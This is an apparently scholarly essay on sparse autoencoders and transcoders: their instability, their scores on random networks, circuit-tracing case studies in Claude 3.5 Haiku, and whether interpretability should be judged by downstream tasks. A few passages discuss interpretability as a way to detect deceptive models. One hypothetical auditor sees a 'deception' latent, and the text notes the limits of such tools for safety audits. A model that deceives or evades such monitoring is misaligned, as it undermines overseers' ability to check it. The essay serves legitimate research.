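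The theory's predictions contradict the usual view that SAEs are unstable. Peng and colleagues tested them by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. The figure for principal component analysis was at most 15 percent and usually about 1 percent.

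Peng and colleagues also found that lost general latents can return. In an SAE with 512 latents, the latent for inputs starting with "a" was active on 96 percent of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding "a" latent was active on only 24 percent of them, because a new latent for "ab" was active instead. In still larger SAEs, the general latent recovered. This experiment raised L0 from 32 to 128 as width increased, so the recovery can't be attributed to width alone. When they gave the smaller SAEs the higher L0 as well, the temporary loss disappeared. They suggest that splitting may mostly come from too low an L0.

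A higher L0 tends to make latents harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between their measures. Raising L0 may also be an incomplete repair, since Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the width or L0 isn't enough to remove absorption.

Part of the disagreement is about how strong features are. In the absorbed solution, the general latent's activation is the general feature's strength minus a multiple of the specific feature's. If the specific feature can be the stronger one, the result can be negative. Latents can't have negative activations, so the solution no longer reconstructs the activation exactly. Peng and colleagues assume that the specific feature can be stronger. In Chanin and colleagues' main toy example, both features always had strength 1, so the subtraction gave exactly zero. But when they let the general feature's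 strength vary, the SAE still merged the two directions. The general latent's activation was only 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and zero when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. So an SAE with an L1 penalty will still absorb features when this causes some reconstruction error, because absorption makes its latents sparser.

The measurements are also less reassuring than they seem. Peng and colleagues count two directions as a match when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose used, but at that threshold only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. A match is also easier to find in a dictionary up to 32 times larger. When the SAEs had the same width but were trained on different data, the share of matches ranged from 26 to 59 percent, and the low end is no better than the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose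 found with different seeds. The theory also assumes that activations are exact sums of a few features, and the error that Engels and colleagues measured inside language models suggests that they may not be, though embeddings of whole texts could be simpler in this respect.

Matryoshka training also leaves open whether split and absorbed features can be repaired. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same latents appear in every run or at every L0.

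### Does discovery need a unique set?

Defenders can reply that none of this matters much for discovery. Someone who wants to know why people click on headlines needs only some valid concepts, not a single definitive list, and can test each suggestion on new data. For this purpose, two latents for L are as good as one, and sometimes better. If two runs with different seeds suggest different hypotheses and both pass the test, both are useful to the researcher.

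One run can include a latent that another misses. If each run had an independent 30 percent chance of including a latent for some useful concept (an invented figure), the probability that at least one of five runs included it would be $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83 percent. Five runs take five times as much training, but SAEs for text analysis take little compute to train.

Training several times with different seeds helps with seed variation because that variation is random. It works less well for absorption, which the training objective favors in every run. If more specific latents take over the clearest cases of a general concept, all five of five runs may have a general latent that doesn't fire on those cases, or no general latent at all, and a researcher may see only the specific concepts. Training at several widths or with a nested loss would help more than training again with a new seed.

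The reply also covers only claims that a researcher can check without the latent. It doesn't defend the claim that a model lacks a concept because no latent for it is active, since that latent may have holes or be missing. It also doesn't defend the claim that a particular latent is one of the parts the model computes with. A latent that disappears when the seed changes is a poor candidate for such a part, and researchers would at least have to show that it reappears with other seeds.

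## Would random directions do as well?

Even a latent that appears with every training seed might describe only the model's input text. To test this, one group trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and another trained partly random SAEs on ordinary language models. Several of the usual scores hardly changed.

This is a deeper problem than losing a benchmark. An SAE that loses to a linear probe may still have found the model's concepts, as Marks argued, and people took its readable latents as evidence that it had. If latents are just as readable in a network that has learned nothing, that evidence is much weaker. The defence based on discovery is also weaker, at least for discoveries about the model itself, because a latent with a convincing name might have appeared whatever the model had learned.

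### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used each model in five versions:

- the normal trained model
- a model in which random noise, with the same mean and variance, replaces every weight matrix
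- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word looks different each time it occurs

They then scored 100 latents from each SAE by auto-interpretation. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones where the latent was active. In the smallest models, latents from random networks scored lower than those from trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random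 networks about as well as those of trained ones.

Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure comes from the text. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many sparse features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions are different, but the features are the same and just as sparse, so an SAE can still find them. The simplest feature is the identity of a word. "Vegetables" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and a random network passes it along without learning anything about food. The control breaks the link between a word and its embedding, which is why its latents were unreadable. In toy experiments, a small random network also made unstructured noise look sparser, so networks may add some structure of their own. Heap and colleagues left open which effect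 matters more.

### What the scores miss

The latents of random networks did differ from those of trained ones, but the average score didn't register it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, in the texts where it is most active, the spread is the entropy

$$-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

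This is 0 for a latent that is active on a single token. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low. Here are some latents from the 6.9-billion-parameter model:

| Network | Layer | Description (shortened) | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | The colour "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
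| Trained | 16 | Death, mourning and memorials | 0.544 | 0.867 |
| Trained | 20 | Parts of surnames | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Random | 24 | The word "vegetables" | 0.000 | 0.960 |
| Random | 16 | Polite expressions of gratitude | 0.047 | 0.946 |

A latent for a single word gets a high score because it is easy to describe, while a more interesting latent, such as one for mourning, scores lower. Averaging these scores therefore rewards an SAE for finding single-word latents.

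The last row has a worse problem: its description is wrong but still scored 0.946. The texts listed for that latent contain no expressions of gratitude. They share the word piece "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir", and the scoring model may have noticed that the marks kept falling on the same letters. The scores are also a poor measure of the SAE's quality. When Heap and colleagues trained a tiny SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions and four active per token, it explained clearly less variance, but its auto-interpretation scores were about the same.

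The claim became narrower as the paper was revised. Its title in January 2025 was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the present title is about the metrics. Heap and colleagues now say that average scores can't show that SAEs learn anything extra from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra. This narrower claim fits their results better, since their own measure of spread distinguishes trained networks from randomly initialized ones. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

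### Recovering features that researchers planted

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the second group began with artificial data whose true features it knew. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. The group gave each of four SAE designs exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. It counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

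In the first version, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200. An SAE can rebuild activations without the right directions because there are so many ways to combine wrong ones. There are more than $10^{51}$ ways to pick 20 latents out of 3,200, and in a space of only 100 dimensions, some of those combinations will come fairly close to any given point.

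In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to real text. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them very common. With these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for roughly 60 percent of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing the other 91 percent of features.

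Defenders can fairly object that real activations may differ from the artificial ones, whose features occur independently, whereas real features tend to occur together. The group answers that SAEs that fail an easy test would do worse on a harder one. But the test isn't easy in every respect. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, while an SAE with an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B uses one latent for every 14, although nobody knows how many features are really active there. TopK SAEs succeeded on the artificial data, but on real activations they did no better against random baselines than other designs. Tests on artificial data can therefore make SAEs look either worse or better than they are on real activations.

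The group also ran its four designs on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. At an L0 of 20, the average best match between true and learned directions was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three. Chanin got 0.56 to 0.79 on the same kind of data using the benchmark's recommended training settings. The two measures aren't identical, but poor recovery may be partly due to how the SAE is trained.

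### SAEs with frozen parts

On real activations there is no list of true features, so the group built SAEs that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. It made three kinds:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- In the frozen encoder, the patterns that activate the latents are random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.
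- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.

The last one came from observing an ordinary SAE during training. After 5 percent of training, the SAE explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns give accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

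| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The group concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for probing and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing.

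Those figures take the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The soft-frozen SAE does well on interpretability and editing, but with five latents it loses more than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The frozen decoder is the best baseline at probing and the worst at editing. Across three layers, two SAE designs and three seeds, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing.

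The soft-frozen SAE is also much less random than its name suggests. The group calculates that the chance of any starting direction lying within 0.8 of a given feature is below $10^{-300}$, and infers that such an SAE can't be finding features. But a direction may satisfy the limit and still learn a good deal. If $w_0$ is the starting direction and $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to it, training may choose

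$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a feature is almost at right angles to a random $w_0$, so $u$ can point straight at it. The latent's cosine similarity with the feature is then about 0.6, while a random direction's would typically be 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows 0.31, which may be why the editing score fell only to 0.68. The encoder is trained without any such limit, and a latent's interpretability depends on when the encoder activates it. When the encoder was random, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

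The results show that an SAE can get good scores with directions far from the ones it would normally learn, which makes the scores poor evidence, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing. The group calls its findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three frozen versions alongside it.

### Scoring latents without descriptions

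Defenders can reply that an average auto-interpretation score was never a good measure, and Chanin's audit supports them. He scored the same SAE five times and calculated that two scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is barely measurable. When he trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, he couldn't reliably tell them apart by their scores. A tie between a trained and a random SAE is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good. But high scores were among the main reasons for trusting latents, so this reply also weakens some of the defenders' own evidence.

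A score that doesn't depend on a written description of each latent might help, because a bad score may reflect a bad description of a good latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses such a score. A judge sees five short texts, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose did this themselves for 56 latents from a small language model and were right 65 percent of the time, where guessing gives 20 percent. A third of the latents scored over 80 percent and one in seven scored under 30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the two researchers did, with a correlation of 0.85.

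They also used the method to check whether a latent means the same thing at every strength. All five texts activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength from the rest. If a latent only marks whether a concept is present, nobody should be able to pick out the odd text except by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B picked it out up to 51 percent of the time, when four texts activated the latent strongly and one weakly. A name based on a latent's strongest examples may therefore not fit its weaker ones.

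This removes the errors that come from writing descriptions, and it would have avoided the "gratitude" latent's bad label because it requires no label. It doesn't answer the objection about random networks. The test measures whether people can see what a latent responds to, and they can do that in a random network too. For example, a latent for "vegetables" in an untrained model would easily pass the odd-one-out test, since the four texts would all contain the word.

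### What intervention adds

Defenders can reply more strongly by citing latents that researchers have confirmed by changing them and watching the output. Reading examples shows only that a latent correlates with some kind of text, a point Paulo and Belrose make about scoring by description. Switching off the apostrophe latent made an "s" less likely to follow, and steering along the toxic-persona latent made a model misbehave. Researchers couldn't get results like these from an untrained network, because it doesn't produce meaningful text.

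The frozen SAEs are a harder test of this reply because they run on a trained model. On RAVEL, which tests interventions, the soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one, but the SAEs with fully random directions did clearly worse. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change Paris's location but leaves everything else alone. The frozen-decoder SAE's gain over that baseline was only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so a tie there shows only that editing hardly worked with any of them.

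RAVEL is also a weak intervention test for this purpose. It learns from examples which latents to change, and it may change many at once. With 73,728 directions to choose from, a search can find a combination that produces a useful edit even if the latents in it mean nothing individually. A claim about a single named latent needs a stricter test, in which the researcher predicts from the name what changing that latent will do, then shows that changing a random direction of the same length, or a latent from a frozen SAE, doesn't have the same effect.

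A demanding version of this tests whole SAEs. If the descriptions capture what the latents do, the network should keep working when a language model predicts each latent's activity from its description and those predictions are fed back in. Paulo and Belrose tried this in separate work, with mostly negative results. Even descriptions with high scores weren't good enough to replace the latents.

### Exploring text and explaining a model

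How much this matters depends on how the latents are used. Someone exploring a dataset with an SAE wants a description of the text, so latents that describe the text are acceptable. In hypothesis generation, a concept counts only if it predicts the outcome on new data, and that test doesn't depend on where the latent came from.

The objection does raise the standard for such tools a little. If most latents stand for single words, counting words would find the same things with less computation. A researcher could check this by running the same procedure on a reader model with random weights. Only hypotheses that the trained model finds and the random one misses, such as one about tone, justify using a language model.

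Claims about a model's reasoning are more vulnerable to this objection. Suppose an auditor sees a latent labelled "deception" become active while a model answers a question about a fraud trial. A latent that only tracks words like "fraud" would also be active, and might be active even in an untrained network. The label is a reason to investigate, but to say that the model is itself being deceptive, the auditor would need to change the latent and find that the model's honesty changes too, including on texts that never mention deceit. Researchers who trace circuits through a model rely on interventions for the same reason.

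## Should basic science be judged by downstream tasks?

Circuit tracing is also the main evidence for the most ambitious defence of SAEs, which holds that SAEs and related tools are scientific instruments for learning how networks compute. On this view, such knowledge can take years to become useful, and an SAE performing worse than a linear probe shows only that one application isn't ready yet.

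Olah gave an early version of this argument in 2023, when he wrote that his group's research aimed to "create a foundation for mechanistic interpretability research". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues make the case most directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They compare their tools to a microscope, whose worth depends on the discoveries it makes possible, and call case studies "ultimately the best judge of a method's value". By that standard, the defence depends on what researchers have discovered with the tools.

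### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the model gets from one representation to the next. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. An SAE latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it is hard to work out how one latent affects another through an MLP.

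To get around this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024. A transcoder is also a wide, sparse dictionary, but it reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its latents can stand in for the MLP's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the latents $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

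$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The largest dictionary they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million latents, about 235 of which are active on a given token.

Replacing every MLP with these latents gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases and ones the original got wrong. That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each MLP's output that the latents fail to reproduce, as "error nodes", and keep the attention pattern (which tokens the model draws information from) fixed. The output then matches exactly, though the steps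 leading to it may still differ from the original model's.

From this they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likely outputs. The edge from a node $s$ to a latent $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is a weight that holds for this prompt. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold. With invented numbers, a latent for the word "rabbit" might receive 3 from a rhyme latent (activation 2, weight 1.5), 1 from a latent for carrots and −0.5 from an error node. The total is 3.5, and the latent is active if its threshold is lower than that.

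A full graph can have millions of edges. The default pruning removes about 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. A person then groups latents that do similar jobs. The result describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by changing those latents in the original.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the choice of "rabbit" back to the line break, where latents for the sound of "it" were activating latents for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

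When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". They then suppressed the latents for both words and turned up a "green" latent from another poem, trying this at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The researchers found that the "rabbit" latents contributed to the word "like" by activating latents that usually come before a comparison.

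In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. Some of the lines were strained, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

These results are stronger than ordinary steering results because the latent worked only at the line break and affected a word several tokens later. A latent that simply made "green" more likely should have worked at other tokens too. However, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the dictionary lacked the right latents or the model hadn't planned.

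It's less clear that anyone needed a sparse dictionary to find this planning. Other researchers had already found signs of look-ahead in a chess network and, more tentatively, in language models. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools such as linear probes may be enough once someone has a hypothesis, and that a program can find the relevant token or layer by trying them all. A researcher who suspected planning could therefore have trained probes for the final word at every token. The graph's advantage is that nobody had to suspect planning first. The group thinks it wouldn't have guessed many of its findings, but it didn't write down its guesses beforehand or run a blinded comparison.

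### Adding 36 and 59

The addition case is similar. To add 36 and 59, the model uses several paths at once. One estimates that the sum is around 92. Another handles only the last digits, where a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes answers that end in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

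Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

More persuasively, the last-digit latent was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In an academic citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is $1959 + 36 = 1995$. When the researchers replaced the latent with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

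In a joint overview of circuit research, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode cite evidence that language models add by placing numbers along a helix and using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show a table of separate cases. The researchers attribute this to transcoders, which can "shatter" a geometric structure into pieces. Interventions on the pieces can still work, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that a graph describes the computation in the right terms.

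### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Many of the failures occur because the graphs take the attention pattern as given. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model found it by attending to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise omits how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

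The reconstruction error is also large, about 22 percent for the biggest Haiku dictionary. When a prompt asked for password-stealing software in garbled spelling, the model refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Feature splitting is also a problem. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them.

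Because the interventions hold the altered layers at their new values, they guarantee some agreement between graph and model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output. When Ameisen's group compared the replacement model with the real one more broadly, the effects of a change pointed in similar directions one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

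The authors don't think the method is ready for safety work. They write that if it found nothing wrong with a model, that should count as only modest evidence that the model isn't dangerous.

### The same circuits in plain neurons

Researchers usually train dictionaries because they consider single neurons too polysemantic to study. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this for circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argued that earlier work had compared SAEs with the wrong MLP values. An MLP computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. Earlier work had used the entries of that vector as the baseline, while Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing.

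Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The parents" should lead to "are" and not "is". They ranked the units by estimated influence, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. A circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right verb. If the whole model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3.6 and the preference with nothing kept is 0, the faithfulness is 0.9.

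Circuits of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. SAEs still did slightly better than neurons, but this advantage disappeared with RelP, a better way of estimating influence that needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error and dictionary training.

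Arora and colleagues then repeated one of Anthropic's best-known cases. When Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated latents for Texas before answering "Austin". Lindsey's group changed the answer to "Sacramento" by replacing the Texas latents with California ones. In the chat version of Llama, Arora and colleagues traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's latents. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. A single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

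A sparse circuit can still be hard to read. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also knew which groups to look for because Anthropic had already published them, so this case tests whether neurons can confirm a discovery more than whether they can help make one. Other experiments in the paper, on how a model represents its user, did produce new results.

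The SAE comparison also doesn't cover cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that theirs clearly outperformed neurons, but their baseline included only neurons above an activation threshold, which Arora's group considers inadequate. So the basic-science defence may be right that tracing circuits teaches us about networks, but still overstate how much sparse dictionaries contribute.

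### The case for asking for results now

Before SAEs became popular, critics already worried that interpretability research lacked practical tests. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper said that most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding. He wanted more engineering in the mix, partly because applications help show whether the field is making progress.

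Smith and colleagues, who published their negative results in the same month as the rhyme study, started from the premise that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious tasks, they "should enable us to do something new today". SAE research has no ground truth, and the team doubted that a model has a set of true concepts to find. Researchers can therefore find readable latents encouraging for years without evidence that the method works, while a task with an objective score provides an external check. The team thought transcoders were also unlikely to transform the field soon.

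Marks thought that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he gives another reason to test it on downstream tasks. He argues that using an insight to solve a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, is evidence that the insight is real. This standard is easier to meet than building a product, because the problem can be artificial. Barez, Haklay and colleagues are stricter and would judge interpretability by whether it supports "concrete decisions and interventions beyond interpretability research itself".

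DeepMind's premise is reasonable if usefulness grows gradually with understanding. The team thought this was possible, since a decent approximation could be enough to debug a strange failure or detect a deceptive model. The premise is weaker if the goal requires near-complete understanding, as enumerative safety does, because a list of features could be nearly useless until it is finished. But defenders who argue this need a reason to expect that the list can be finished, and the scaling results offer little support for that.

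*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of full understanding. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and cites progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Those circuits come from training the language model itself to be sparse, so the essay's case for ambitious interpretability doesn't depend on SAEs.

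Kantamneni and Engels accepted part of the case for patience. They wrote that many great scientific advances took years to prove useful, and that it seemed reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious future version of SAEs, but they distinguished this from believing that current SAEs are great. The case for patience supports funding more research, but not using a tool before it works.

### What would count against the defence

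Defenders of sparse autoencoders can appeal to future benefits whatever the results, unless they say what would change their minds. The microscope comparison does suggest some tests.

One way to judge basic science is to check whether different instruments agree. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit the researchers knew. A real circuit may compute an intermediate result in one layer and use it in the next. Because a cross-layer latent can write straight to later layers, the dictionary can skip the intermediate result and still predict the right output. The sparsity penalty can reward this because it uses fewer active latents. The researchers also found preliminary signs of this problem in real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations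 of the same behaviour. This is early evidence, since a post with the same title says they did the work in a week.

This bias tends to remove steps, so it probably didn't create the Texas step between Dallas and Austin. The graph's direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more suspect. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, where the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen latents that the cross-layer graph collapsed into the first layer.

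The defence would also be weaker if methods that need fewer resources kept making the same discoveries. The neuron result is some evidence of this, as is the success of older language models at guessing the causes of strange behaviour. Researchers could test this by giving one group attribution graphs and another group neurons, probes and a language model, then comparing how many confirmed mechanisms each group finds in the same time.

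Finally, the share of prompts that yield insight should rise as the tools improve. If it stayed near a quarter despite larger dictionaries and better treatment of attention, that would suggest a problem with the approach. If, after several more years, no discovery had let anyone solve even a toy problem that others couldn't, Marks's kind of validation would still be missing. None of these outcomes would show that networks can't be understood, but each would be a reason to look for another method.

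### What the laboratories did next

The two sides moved closer together than their March 2025 papers suggest. Nanda and Jack Lindsey, the lead author of the rhyme study, helped write the opening section of the joint overview. The section takes the basic-science view that interpretability is closer to biology than to engineering. But it also says that existing interpretability tools are good enough to answer many important questions, and that the field should turn towards practical insights and use that experience to guide new methods.

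Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme published Circuit Tracer, a library that draws attribution graphs for open models, and EleutherAI released its own library. The public website Neuronpedia added an interface, and people had used it to make more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the overview. These replications found the Texas step again in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, but in many other cases error nodes hid the important parts.

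Nanda's later work at DeepMind on comparing models followed the plan his team had announced. Anthropic was still using interpretability in its safety tests in June 2026. Arora and colleagues went on to build an automated pipeline that traces and describes circuits of neurons without a sparse dictionary.

Goodfire has a more practical goal. In *Intentional Design*, it proposes using interpretability to steer what a model learns during training. The company sells this kind of work, and in its essay on optimism for interpretability it is correspondingly confident that the underlying science is within reach.

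*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* also applies transcoders to ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences rather than language, and reports recovering 82 to 89 percent of the original performance. The microscope comparison can be tested more literally here, because a biologist can check a claim about a protein in the laboratory.
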